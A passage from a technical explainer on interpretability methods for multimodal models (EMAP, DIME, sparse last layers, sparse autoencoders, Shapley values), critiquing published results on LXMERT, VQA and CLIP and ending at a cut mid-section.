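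People usually use EMAP to measure the gap, which is the accuracy lost to the projection. An interaction affects the gap only if it changes whether an answer is right. In the photograph of the glass table, the projection lowers the score for "glass" from 6 to 5. If "wood" has an additive score of 4, "glass" still wins, and the gap is zero for that question.

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* that EMAP can miss interactions that don't improve a model's performance. They tested it on synthetic datasets with known structure. As expected, a network lost 43.5 points of F1 under EMAP when the label depended on both inputs together, and none when one input held all the information. When the labels were random, the gap was only 0.6 points, even though their own measure, which uses Shapley values, attributed 57.8% of that network's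 behaviour to interactions. The network had learned to combine its inputs in a way that didn't help it predict the labels, so removing the interactions barely changed its score.

Rare classes cause the same problem in real data. Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks to sort blood-forming cells into four types from RNA and protein measurements. By their measure, predictions for the two rarest types depended heavily on combining RNA and protein data, but those types made up only 460 of 7,132 cells, and the EMAP gap was zero. A VQA model could likewise combine image and question only for rare kinds of question, and the average over a test set would not show it.

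They also object that EMAP needs correct answers and describes only a whole dataset. This is a fair objection to the gap, but less so to the table of scores used to compute it. In the two-by-two example, the squared deviations from the grand mean add up to 17, with 9 from differences between questions, 4 from differences between photographs and 4 from interactions. By this breakdown, which uses no correct answers, just under a quarter of the variation in the score of "glass" is cross-modal.

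EMAP can also be used to examine single cases. Hessel and Lee looked at tweets where the projection changed LXMERT's prediction from right to wrong. One had a picture of a dog with eyebrows, which they thought might be hard to make out without the caption. They were rightly reluctant to conclude much from individual cases, since EMAP shows that the pairing mattered but not which region or word was responsible. DIME adds that information.

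Even for a single answer, the interaction depends on the rest of the test set. Suppose the question about the wall is replaced with "Which material is the table?", which gets the same scores as the original question, 6 and 2. The two rows are now identical, and the interaction for the original question and photograph drops from +1 to 0, although the model hasn't changed. EMAP measures how much the effect of the image varies with the question, and there is no such variation in a test set where every question has the same meaning. A result for LXMERT on VQA 2.0 is therefore specific to that dataset's mix of questions.

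The number of pairings EMAP requires grows with the square of the sample size. One sample of 500 questions takes 250,000 pairings, and the 15 samples used for each LXMERT figure take 3.75 million. All 1.1 million pairs in VQA 2.0 would take more than a trillion. LXMERT's word layers need to run only once per question and its region layers once per image, but its five cross-modality layers must run for every pairing.

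CLIP is far cheaper. Its score is u·v/τ, and the average of a dot product over many texts is the dot product with the average text vector. If ū and v̄ are the average image and text vectors, the interaction is exactly

(u − ū)·(v − v̄) / τ

which needs no more encoder runs than there are images and texts. CLIP has no cross-modality layers, but the formula shows that its scores can still contain interactions. The synthetic task above, where the label was the sign of a dot product, has the same structure.

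### Questions about things that aren't in the picture

The most serious objection to EMAP is that it relies mostly on mismatched pairs. In a sample of 500, each question is paired with its own image and 499 others. "What colour is the hydrant?" has no right answer for a photograph of a kitchen, and a model trained on sensible pairs may respond to it unpredictably. Mismatched pairs make up 99.8% of the table, so they largely determine the averages, and the optimality proof is mostly about how well EMAP fits the model's outputs on them.

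Hessel and Lee chose this deliberately, following earlier statistical work on additive approximations. If EMAP averaged each question only over images that suit it, the average for the hydrant question would come entirely from pictures with hydrants, and EMAP would attribute the effect of their contents to the question.

Still, the choice can distort the result. Suppose an answer scores 6 for every matched pair and 1 for every mismatched one. Each row and column average is then 1.01, and EMAP attributes 4.99 of the 6 points to interaction, although the score may reflect only whether the question fits the picture. LXMERT was trained partly on this kind of task, matching texts to images. If a match raised every answer's score equally, the accuracy gap would not change, because the ranking of answers would stay the same.

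Some reactions to mismatched images do change the ranking of the answers. In the original VQA data, "yes" was usually the right answer to questions beginning "Do you see a". When EMAP pairs such a question with 499 other photographs, a good model will mostly answer "no". The question's average then favours "no", while a text-only model trained on the data would have said "yes". EMAP can therefore give the wrong answer to a question that could be answered without the image. This may partly explain why LXMERT's projection scored below the text-only network on VQA 2.0, and it means the 30-point drop could overstate how often LXMERT needed the picture. VQA 2.0's partner images reduce the bias towards "yes" but don't make the other 499 images suitable for the question.

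There is some evidence on whether the kind of unsuitable image matters. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much worse small generative models predict a text when its image is replaced. With document images and a pretrained image encoder, a plain grey image raised the loss (the average negative log-probability per token) by 0.82, and an image from another document raised it by 0.89. Without the encoder, the increases were 0.10 and 0.09. The two replacements had similar effects, which is mildly reassuring. But this measurement changes only the image, so, like the fall from 6 to 2 in the example, it doesn't separate the image's own contribution from the interaction.

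### Generative models

Hessel and Lee's 2020 results are for LXMERT, a 2019 model, so they don't show how far LLaVA or the Qwen-VL models combine their inputs. The algorithm would work on these models too. A researcher would fix a list of candidate answers and record the log-probability of each one for every image-question pairing. If the answers are one token long, one run of the model per pairing gives all of them. Log-probabilities can replace logits because, within a pairing, the two differ by the same amount for every token, so EMAP ranks the answers identically.

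*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) measures something related in generative models. It estimates how much information about the answer comes from the text alone, from the image alone, from either one, and only from both together, which is called synergy. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, synergy was 0.32 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision and 0.30 for the 72-billion-parameter version, while the score for text alone rose from 0.45 to 0.87. These results suggest that the larger model relied more on the text and combined the inputs no more than the smaller one did. The scores are amounts of information and don't translate into points of accuracy.

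The method most similar to EMAP is in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026), which studies models that take sound as well as images. The paper pairs two clips that share a question, such as whether a cello is audible, but have different answers, and runs the model on all four combinations of image and audio. It splits the score, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other, into an image effect, an audio effect and an interaction, much as in the two-by-two table above. For questions about sound, the image effect should be zero, but in models built on Qwen2.5-Omni and in MiniCPM-o, it was about as large as the audio effect.

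Ma and Lin kept the question fixed, so they measured the interaction between image and audio, which can't replace EMAP's measure of the interaction between image and question. But both clips belonged to the same question, so the question made sense in all four cells of each table, and each table took only four runs of the model.

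## DIME: separate explanations for single-input and combined effects

EMAP measures how much a score depends on the pairing of image and question, but it treats each input as a whole. DIME (short for disentangled multimodal explanations) explains the contributions of individual image regions and words. Lyu and colleagues split the target score into the same two parts as EMAP, an additive score and an interaction, then run LIME on each part as if it were a separate model.

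### Four explanations of one answer

In DIME, LIME masks one input at a time, so each part of the score has one explanation for the image and one for the question.

| | Image regions | Question words |
|---|---|---|
| Additive score | How much each region raises "glass", on average over questions | How much each word raises "glass", on average over pictures |
| Interaction | How much more or less the region raises it under this question | How much more or less the word raises it for this picture |

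The constant that EMAP cannot assign to either input doesn't affect DIME, because it only changes the surrogate's intercept and leaves the weights alone.

For the photograph of the glass table, LXMERT's image-only map highlights the bottle, the wine glass and the table, all of which suggest "glass" even without the question. The interaction map highlights only the table. Plain LIME highlights parts of the table and the bottle. A high weight for the word "table" in the question-only explanation would suggest that the model guessed the answer from the question alone. A high weight in the interaction explanation would mean that the word raised the score for "glass" more for this photograph than for the average one.

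The two parts add up to the model's score for every mask, and LIME's weights are linear in the score. The two image maps therefore add up to the plain LIME map, provided LIME uses the same masks and a least-squares or ridge fit. With a large sample of questions, the image-only map is almost exactly the average of the LIME maps that the photograph would get under all of them. The interaction map is the LIME map for the actual question minus that average. Some invented weights show the effect:

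| Region | Plain LIME, table question | Image-only map | Interaction map, table question | Interaction map, wall question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Bottle | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wine glass | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the last column, the question is "What colour is the wall?", and none of the three objects affects the score of "glass". Each object still gets a weight of −1 in the interaction map, which cancels its weight of 1 in the image-only map. A negative weight in an interaction map therefore means that the region raised the score less than it does under the average question, not necessarily that it lowered the score.

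DIME also resolves a case in which plain LIME misleads. If either the table region or the word "table" is enough for the model to answer "glass", plain LIME gives the region a weight of 0. Yet the region raises the score for "glass" under most questions in the sample, because they don't contain the word. DIME gives the region about +1 in the image-only map and about −1 in the interaction map. If the model instead needs both the region and the word, the two weights are about 0 and +1.

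The glass-table maps do not fully support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the model answered "glass" because of the table and not the bottle. The bottle also raised the score, through the image-only part, and the interaction map shows where the combination had its effect but not how much it contributed to the answer. An interaction that added one point of a six-point score could produce the same pattern as one that added five. To test the conclusion, a researcher would have to check whether "glass" still beats "wood" on the additive score alone.

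### Storing the pairings

Splitting one score requires averages over N questions, N images and all N × N pairings. LIME repeats the split for every masked version of the image, so a direct implementation would run the model about N² times per mask. With 100 image-question pairs and 800 masks, explaining the image alone would take about eight million runs.

Lyu and colleagues instead run the model once on all N × N pairings and store the logits in a table. Masking a photograph changes only its own row. For each mask, they run the masked photograph with each of the N questions, put the results in that row and recompute the averages. Explaining the image now takes 80,000 runs, and explaining the question takes another 80,000. Filling the table takes 10,000 more, but the same table serves all 100 pairs. Plain LIME would need 800 runs per input, so DIME still needs about N times as many. Qin and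 colleagues counted an average of about 264,000 model calls per explanation of LXMERT.

A researcher can compute the maps without the full table. Its other rows stay the same for every mask, so they shift all the masked scores by the same amount, which changes only the intercept. The researcher needs those rows only to find the size of the additive score and the interaction.

CLIP further reduces the computation, as it did for EMAP. The average text vector stands in for all the questions, so each masked photograph needs only one run of the image encoder.

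The equations for DIME contain an error. Lyu and colleagues write the three averages as sums, without dividing by N or N². Their pseudocode takes averages, as does Hessel and Lee's algorithm for EMAP. Implementing the equations as written with N = 100 would make the first two terms 100 times too large and the third 10,000 times too large.

### A task with a known rule

DIME's explanations can be checked on the synthetic task from the LIME section, whose rule adds the numbers in lists a and b to the products of their pairs. A correct explanation of the first list's own contribution should match the numbers in a, and a correct explanation of the interaction should match the products. Lyu and colleagues explained 1,000 test cases and correlated the ten weights for the first list with each set of true values.

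| True values | DIME, first list alone | DIME, interaction | Plain LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a | 0.982 | 0.027 | 0.700 |
| Numbers in b | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.006 |
| Products of a and b | −0.001 | 0.960 | 0.627 |

Each DIME explanation matches its own target and has almost no correlation with the others. The results for the second list are similar, at 0.979 and 0.947 for DIME.

The separation works because masking a₁ removes a₁ + a₁b₁ from the total. Over many different lists b, a₁b₁ averages to about zero, since b₁ is negative as often as it is positive. That leaves a₁ as the first list's own contribution, and subtracting it from the full effect gives a₁b₁.

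This is good evidence that the procedure does what the formula is meant to do, but the task is unusually easy for it. The two lists are independent, so any a paired with any b is a normal input. In VQA, most pairings combine a question with a picture it doesn't fit, a problem DIME inherits from EMAP. The ten numbers are also ready-made units that don't overlap, so there is no segmentation to choose. The small shortfalls from 1 may be due to the network rather than DIME. The true values come from the rule that generated the labels, and the network, which was right 97.3% of the time, had learned that rule only approximately.

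### Swapping the question

LXMERT's answers follow no such rule, so Lyu and colleagues used a different check. They took 100 image-question pairs from VQA 2.0, replaced each question with another about the same image, and compared the image maps before and after. They did the same for MDETR, which correctly answers 99.7% of the questions in CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated shapes with questions about their colours, positions and numbers. They measured the change in the maps by cosine distance, which is 0 for two maps with the same pattern of weights and 1 for two unrelated ones.

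| Model and dataset | Image-only map | Interaction map |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT on VQA 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.808 |
| MDETR on CLEVR | 0.005 | 0.295 |

Lyu and colleagues take this to confirm that DIME separates the two effects in large models too. But the small distances follow almost directly from the method. The image-only map is an average over N questions, and the swap replaces one of them. If the others stay the same, the map can change by only about 2/N of the difference between the two questions' LIME maps, or 2% for a sample of 100. This would be true of any model, whether or not the map described it well. The result rules out some coding errors and suggests that the sample was large enough that no single question dominated the average.

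The large distance for the interaction map is also weak evidence. Plain LIME maps change when the question changes too, and a method that returned random numbers would have a distance of about 1, higher than DIME's 0.808. Sampling noise could account for part of DIME's distance, and rerunning the method with the original question would have measured how much.

After swapping the question, Lyu and colleagues still explained the score for the original answer, which no longer makes sense for most new questions. If the new question is about the colour of the wall, the interaction map for "glass" may just be the image-only map with its signs reversed, as in the table of invented weights. It would then differ greatly from the original interaction map without showing which parts of the image the model used to answer the new question.

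More carefully chosen question swaps would be harder tests for DIME. Replacing the original question with "Which material is the table?" should hardly change the interaction map. Replacing it with "What is the bottle made of?" should move the highlighted region from the table to the bottle, even though "glass" would still be the right answer to explain.

### What the maps showed about MDETR and LXMERT

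The maps don't show the size of each part, so Lyu and colleagues also compared the weights. For 100 CLEVR questions, they averaged the absolute weights of the five strongest units in each of MDETR's four explanations. For the image, the interaction weights averaged 1.63, more than four times the image-only weights. For the question, the interaction weights averaged 3.81, and the question-only weights were about 60% of that. They attribute the question-only weights to the question's wording, which often reveals whether the answer is a number, a colour, or yes or no. The larger interaction weights are expected, because a model that is almost perfect on CLEVR has to combine the question with the image.

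DIME was more informative for LXMERT, which makes more mistakes. Annotators looked at the explanations for 140 questions from VQA 2.0, mostly at the interaction map for the image, and judged whether LXMERT had found the regions needed to answer. Lyu and colleagues report that the annotators reached a verdict on 118 questions, but the published counts don't add up to that number.

| LXMERT's answer | Stated total | Found all the regions | Found some | Found none | Actual sum |
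|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87 | 59 | 26 | 22 | 107 |
| Wrong | 31 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| All | 118 | 69 | 35 | 34 | 138 |

The whole surplus of 20 is in the row for correct answers. The text doesn't make clear which figure is wrong. It correctly gives 118 as 84% of the 140 questions, but it also describes 69 cases as half of the total, which fits 138 better.

If 87 is the true number of correct answers, LXMERT found all the necessary regions for between 45% and 68% of them, depending on which counts are too high. The figure for wrong answers was 32%, so LXMERT did better on the questions it got right even at the low end of that range, although 31 wrong answers is a small sample for comparison. The share of correct answers for which it found none of the regions, which matters most to someone worried about lucky guesses, could be between 2% and 25%.

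The verdicts also depend on DIME's map accurately showing what LXMERT used. If the map missed a region that the model used, the annotators would have blamed the model. This is a real possibility, because Qin and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.55 between repeated DIME explanations of LXMERT.

Lyu and colleagues describe three recurring faults, the first of which is heavy reliance on the question's wording. A question that mentions a car can lead LXMERT to answer "street" even when it detects no street in the picture. In another case, the interaction map highlighted the right object, a bat, but the question-only part changed the answer to "glove".

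In 8 cases, LXMERT picked out the wrong object but still gave the right answer because that object shared the relevant property with the correct one. For example, when asked about a dog's paws, it relied on a nearby cat that was also white. Such answers count as correct when measuring accuracy, and a plain LIME map could highlight the cat without showing whether the question had directed the model to it.

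The third fault is that LXMERT tends to name only one colour when an object has two. For a silver and red hydrant, the interaction map gave the red tip a negative weight for the answer "silver and red". Lyu and colleagues infer that the model didn't treat the tip as part of the hydrant. They may be right, but the negative weight could also mean that the tip raised the score less than it would under an average question. Adding the tip's weight in the image-only map to its weight in the interaction map would show whether its total effect was negative.

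### Discrete answers, extra inputs and missing links

DIME needs a continuous score and often fails without one, as it did on the neural-symbolic system.

Generative models provide scores, but the choice between logit and log-probability matters more for DIME than for EMAP. The log-probability of "glass" depends on the scores of all the other tokens, through a term that varies with the image-question pair. Even if the logit of "glass" were the sum of an image term and a question term, its log-probability usually would not be. DIME would then report an interaction that came from the competing answers. Using the logit avoids this for a one-token answer from an open model.

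As with EMAP, the result also depends on the sample of questions. If many were about tables, some of the table region's weight would move from the interaction map to the image-only map.

Adding a third input, such as sound, increases the computation and the number of explanations. The stored table grows from N² to N³ runs, or a million for N = 100, and each mask needs N² runs instead of N. The interaction splits into three pairwise parts and one part that needs all three inputs. Running LIME on every part for every input it involves would produce twelve explanations instead of four. Lyu and colleagues tested DIME only with two inputs.

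*MultiViz* uses second derivatives instead of DIME's averages. It takes the gradient of the score with respect to one word, then the gradient of that result with respect to the pixels. Any term that depends on the image alone or the question alone drops out. In one example, the method highlighted the birds in the picture for the word "birds". It needs access to the model's gradients, whereas DIME needs only the model's scores.

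The Shapley-based score from Wenderoth and colleagues works with more than two inputs, but it rates whole inputs rather than regions or words, and the computation it needs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On synthetic data that required every input, it attributed 98.0% of a network's behaviour to interactions between inputs when there were two, 88.8% when there were three and 64.1% when there were four.

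Even with two inputs, DIME doesn't link particular words to particular regions. For the question "Is the bottle taller than the wine glass?", the interaction explanations could highlight both objects and both nouns. They would look the same if the model had matched "bottle" to the wine glass and "wine glass" to the bottle. *MultiSHAP* (2025) scores every pair of image patch and word separately, based on the four-term difference that separated synergy from redundancy in the LIME example.

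## Sparse linear models on the network's last-layer features

LIME and DIME explain an answer by the regions and words of the input, while a sparse linear model explains it by the network's last-layer features, the numbers the final layer uses to compute its scores. In LXMERT and most other classifiers, that layer is already linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get an answer's score, but the sum has too many terms for a person to follow. ResNet-50, an image classifier, has more than two million of these weights, one from each of its 2,048 features to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced this layer with one in which almost every weight is zero.

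LIME also fits a weighted sum, but to masked versions of one input, so its weights hold only for one photograph and one question. A sparse layer is fitted to the network's feature values on thousands of unmasked examples, and its single set of weights for the answer "glass" applies to every question in the dataset.

### Refitting the last layer

Wong and colleagues freeze the network, run it on every training example and record the features. They rescale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then look for the weights β and intercept β₀ that minimise

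(1/2N) Σ (β·x + β₀ − y)² + λ [ α Σ|β| + ((1 − α)/2) Σβ² ]

Here x is the list of features for one example, y is the target and N is the number of examples. This version is for regression. For classification, they use the corresponding logistic model with the same penalty, called the elastic net. It combines the lasso, which sets many weights to zero, with the ridge penalty, which spreads weight across similar features. α sets the mix and was 0.99 in their timing tests, so the penalty was almost pure lasso.

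λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. They start with a value large enough to make every weight zero and lower it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value. As λ falls, more features enter the sum, and each step gives a complete classifier with its own accuracy. They choose the sparsest classifier whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, and someone who wanted a shorter list of features could accept a larger drop in accuracy.

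For ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough. Wong and colleagues also tested how much of each layer's accuracy came from its ten largest weights per class for images and its five largest per class for text.

| Accuracy (%) | Original layer | Its largest weights only | All its other weights | Sparse layer | Its largest weights only | All its other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
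| Ten kinds of place | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

The sparse layer is usually a point or two less accurate than the original, although it is six points less accurate for places and more accurate for insults. Listing the original layer's largest weights is no substitute for refitting. In the sentiment row, the five features with the largest weights do little better on their own than guessing between two classes, and the original layer is almost as accurate without them.

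People also understood the sparse layer better. In a test on ImageNet, annotators saw pictures of five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, then guessed which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original layer, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The network was adversarially trained, which tends to make pictures of its features easier to recognise, so accuracy may be lower for an ordinary network.

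### Three weights and one answer

Suppose a sparse layer for VQA has three non-zero weights for the answer "glass", and the input is the photograph of the glass table with the question "What is the table made of?" The numbers and feature names below are invented.

| Feature | Value for this input | Weight for "glass" | Contribution to "glass" | Weight for "wood" | Contribution to "wood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
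| Question about a material | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Transparent surface | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wood grain | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Intercept | | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
| Score | | | 4.5 | | 0.0 |

The value for wood grain is negative because the photograph shows less of it than the average example. Its weight is also negative, so their product slightly raises the score of "glass".

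The feature for questions about materials contributes 3 points each to "glass" and "wood". It helps to explain why the model didn't answer "yes" or "two", but not why it answered "glass" rather than "wood". The 4.5-point lead of "glass" over "wood" comes from the other two features, with 3 points from the transparent surface and 1.5 from the wood grain.

The sum doesn't show whether the transparent surface the model responded to was the table, the bottle or the wine glass. Unlike EMAP, it also doesn't separate unimodal contributions from cross-modal interactions. The last layer only adds feature contributions, but LXMERT has already combined image and question in earlier layers, so a single feature may depend on both. For example, the "transparent surface" feature might respond to any glass object in the picture, or only to the one the question mentions.

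### From features back to regions and words

*MultiViz* applies the refit to LXMERT as the last of four stages:

1. Unimodal importance shows which regions and words counted within each input. For LXMERT, the toolkit uses LIME.
2. Cross-modal interactions show how the two inputs affect each other, with DIME's maps or the toolkit's own second-order gradients.
3. Feature representations show what each last-layer feature responds to.
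4. Prediction shows how the sparse layer combines those features into an answer.

The software has to fit the sparse layer before it can show the third stage, because that stage displays the five features with the largest weights for each answer. Fitting the layer to VQA 2.0 took more than 72 hours on one GPU, but the toolkit can reuse the fitted layer for every later explanation.

*MultiViz* traces a feature by using its value as the target score. LIME's maps then show what raised or lowered the feature for the current question. In the invented example, a map could show whether the bottle or the table had raised "transparent surface". The software then finds the dataset examples where the feature's value is highest and draws the same maps for them.

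The weights for "glass" are the same for every input, so ranking features by weight shows the user the same five whether the picture is of a table or a window. Some of them may have values close to zero and contribute almost nothing. Ranking them by weight times value would fit each answer better.

The method also works badly for very rare and very common answers. A rare answer adds so little to overall accuracy that the penalty can remove all its weights. This happened to "abstract", so the five features shown for it were a random selection. For yes-or-no questions, the last-layer features overlapped too much to be informative, so the researchers had to look at earlier layers.

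### Putting names to features

People have to name each feature by looking at its examples, and *MultiViz* tested how consistently they do this. Fifteen people, in three groups of five, each named 12 of LXMERT's features and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted the 180 answers into 29 concepts and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

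| What the group saw for each feature | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One example, with LIME maps | 1.74 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus examples with the highest and lowest values | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| The same, with LIME maps for all the examples | 4.50 | 0.69 |

For one feature, the people who saw a single example suggested "mirror", "brushing teeth", "bathroom" and "material", while one gave no concept. With more examples, three of five people said the feature was about questions asking for a material, and the other two suggested household objects. When the maps also highlighted words such as "countertop" and "wall", all five chose "material". The people in the group with the most information all agreed on 7 of the 12 features.

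Most of the increase in agreement came from the similar examples. Adding maps to the examples raised agreement by only 0.09, which could easily be chance with five people per group. A map for one input, which is all that plain LIME offers, was a poor basis for naming a feature.

However, agreement shows only that a name is plausible, because people who look at the same extreme examples can all make the same mistake. The feature they called "material" might respond to the phrase "made of", or to questions about kitchens and bathrooms, and it might behave differently at moderate values that nobody looked at. A stricter test would be to have people use the name to predict the feature's value for new questions. If the feature detects questions about materials, its value should be high for "Is the table wooden?" and low for "What is the table for?"

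### Two colour features and a swapped channel

*MultiViz* also describes how looking at features led the researchers to a real fault. To find features associated with LXMERT's mistakes, they fitted a separate linear model instead of using the sparse answer layer. This model used the absolute values of the last-layer features to predict whether LXMERT's answer was wrong. Three people then examined the five features with the largest positive weights and found that two of these features consistently related to questions about colour.

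LXMERT was especially bad at blue. Where "blue" was either the correct answer or the answer it gave, its accuracy was 5.5%, and its mistakes on these cases made up 8.8% of all its errors. Selecting cases this way lowers the figure because it includes both the blue objects the model missed and the other objects it wrongly called blue. But a model that recognised 70% of blue objects, and was right 70% of the time when it answered "blue", would still score 54%.

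The researchers then read the source code and found the cause in a public version of LXMERT from Hugging Face. The code that prepared images for the object detector swapped the red and blue values of every pixel. The software released with *MultiViz* also uses this version, but includes a note on which line to disable. Anyone interpreting LXMERT's mistakes about colour should first check the pipeline for this fault.

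The swap happens before the network receives the image, but the paper presents the result as an error at the prediction stage, because the maps showed that LXMERT often found the right object and then named the wrong colour. If a blue car reaches the network as red, a properly working last layer should answer "red". The features led the researchers to the right concept, colour, but using the four stages led them to place the fault in the wrong part of the system. A table of LXMERT's accuracy for each correct answer would probably also have revealed the problem with blue.

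Before repairing the code, the researchers tried to correct the errors by adding 500 training questions, selected in different ways, and retraining only the last layer.

| How they selected the 500 questions | Change in accuracy, cases involving "blue" (points) | Change in accuracy, all questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Where LXMERT was least certain | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| High values on two features unrelated to colour | +2.5 | +0.1 |
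| High values on one colour feature and one unrelated feature | +27.5 | +1.0 |
| High values on both colour features | +30.5 | +1.2 |

This is better evidence for the names than agreement between annotators, because selecting questions by these features turned up useful ones that the annotators had never seen. Choosing cases where LXMERT was uncertain didn't help, because it was confident even when it named the wrong colour. A comparison with 500 questions chosen only for containing the word "colour" would have shown whether the features were necessary.

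### What the original network would have done

The same experiment shows a danger in using a refitted layer as an explanation. The new layer is trained on the correct answers, not on the network's own answers. If the network receives blue objects as red ones, the new layer can learn to answer "blue" when the features indicate red. Its weights would then describe a partly corrected model and hide the fault from an auditor.

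If the sparse layer replaces the original one, the sum is an exact account of how the features produce each score, and users can test it directly. Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors. But if the original layer stays in use, the sparse layer is only a surrogate for it, and similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two behave alike. Models with accuracies of 74.0% and 72.2% could give the same answer on anywhere from 46% to 98% of examples. Layers that share the same features probably agree much more often than the minimum, but researchers should measure the agreement.

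The sparse model and the original differed in one of Wong and colleagues' own tests, on a language model that detects toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating mentions of religions and other identity groups as signs of toxicity, but the sparse layer's features suggested that it now treated them as signs that a comment was harmless. When "christianity" was added to the end of toxic comments, the sparse model's prediction changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time, while the original model classified the same comments as non-toxic 62.2% of the time. The bias was real in the original model, but smaller than in the sparse model. Fitting the sparse layer to the original model's scores instead of the correct labels would make it a closer surrogate.

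Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and correlations of 0.60 and 0.57 with the target. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99 in the regression formula above, the first gets a weight of 0.50 and the second gets zero. In another sample of training examples from the same network, the second might have the slightly higher correlation and replace the first. A zero weight therefore doesn't show that the original network ignored a feature. With α = 0.5, the weights are 0.42 and 0.12, so both features appear, but the list becomes longer.

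In classifying ten kinds of place, the original layer reached 83.6% accuracy with only the ten largest weights per class and 81.2% with only the remaining weights, so either set of features was nearly enough by itself. Without its ten largest weights per class, the sparse layer's accuracy was 10.0%, the same as guessing. The refit made a few features look indispensable even though the original network had good substitutes for them. Repeating the refit on different samples of the data would show which features the method selects consistently.

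### Sparse features in generative models

Generative models such as LLaVA also end in a linear layer, which gives each token in the vocabulary a logit. A researcher could refit that layer for "glass" and "wood", but recent work mostly looks for sparsity elsewhere. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's output as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies false alarms in detecting hazards on construction sites, gives the calculation as

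z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector h is the layer's output, and z is the new list of features, which is four times as long as h. TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. An autoencoder therefore learns new features and limits how many are active for each input. Wong and colleagues' method instead keeps the network's features and limits how many each answer can use.

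A researcher who trained an autoencoder on the vector that enters the output layer wouldn't need to refit that layer. If w is the original weight vector for "glass" and d is a feature's column of W_dec, then a feature with activation z contributes z(w·d) to the logit. The logit is therefore the sum of at most 32 such contributions, a constant, and an error of w·(h − ĥ). The researcher can compute this error for every example, while a refitted layer can differ from the original in ways that its accuracy doesn't show.

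*Line of Sight* (2025) trained autoencoders on image and text data together in open vision-language models. The autoencoders had about 32,000 features, of which five were active on average. The features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its training data, so the paper recommends balancing the numbers of image and text tokens. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) includes exploratory experiments on how image and text representations correspond in LLaVA-1.5.

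When the features come from an earlier layer, their effect on the answer also depends on all later layers, so no list of weights can show it. The researcher has to change a feature and see whether the answer changes. *SAVERA* (2026) reports that Pach and colleagues altered the output of a multimodal language model by changing sparse features in a vision encoder.

The names of these features are guesses unless someone tests them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* ranks features by how well they separate images with and without a labelled property, such as the presence of a worker or an excavator, and checks the ranking on held-out images. This is a firmer basis for a name than a few extreme examples, but it only works for properties that have already been labelled.

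## Shapley values and grouped surrogates that score regions and words together

Shapley values score image regions and question words directly, whereas a sparse last layer identifies features that someone must then trace back to regions and words. The method masks both inputs together, so regions and words are scored on the same scale. Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among the players. Here the players are the regions and words, and the winnings are the target score.

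### Adding units in every possible order

Suppose LXMERT starts with a blank photograph and a question made only of mask tokens, and the 42 units then appear one at a time. Each new unit changes the logit of "glass", and the unit gets the credit for that change. The bottle may add a lot if it appears first and almost nothing if the glass table is already visible. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

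φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of units, and v(S) is the target score when only the units in the set S are visible. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n units in which exactly the units in S come before i.

Forty-two units can be ordered in about 1.4 × 10⁵¹ ways. Many of these orders share masks, but an exact calculation would still take more than four trillion model runs, so researchers sample random orders. One order takes 43 runs and gives a rough estimate of every unit's Shapley value, and averaging over more orders reduces the noise.

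The one region and one word used to test LIME can be added in only two orders. If the answer needs both, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each averages 0.5 across the two orders. If either is enough, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each again averages 0.5. Shapley values therefore give the same result for synergy and redundancy, just as LIME does when it masks both inputs together.

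Unlike LIME's weights, Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score for the full input and the score for the fully masked one. If the segmentation cuts a table into five pieces and the model needs all of them, Shapley values give each piece 1/5, for a total of 1, while LIME gives each piece 1/16. Shapley values don't attribute the score for the fully masked input to any region or word, so if LXMERT already favours "yes" for a blank picture and a blank question, they don't explain that preference.

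### Image and text shares

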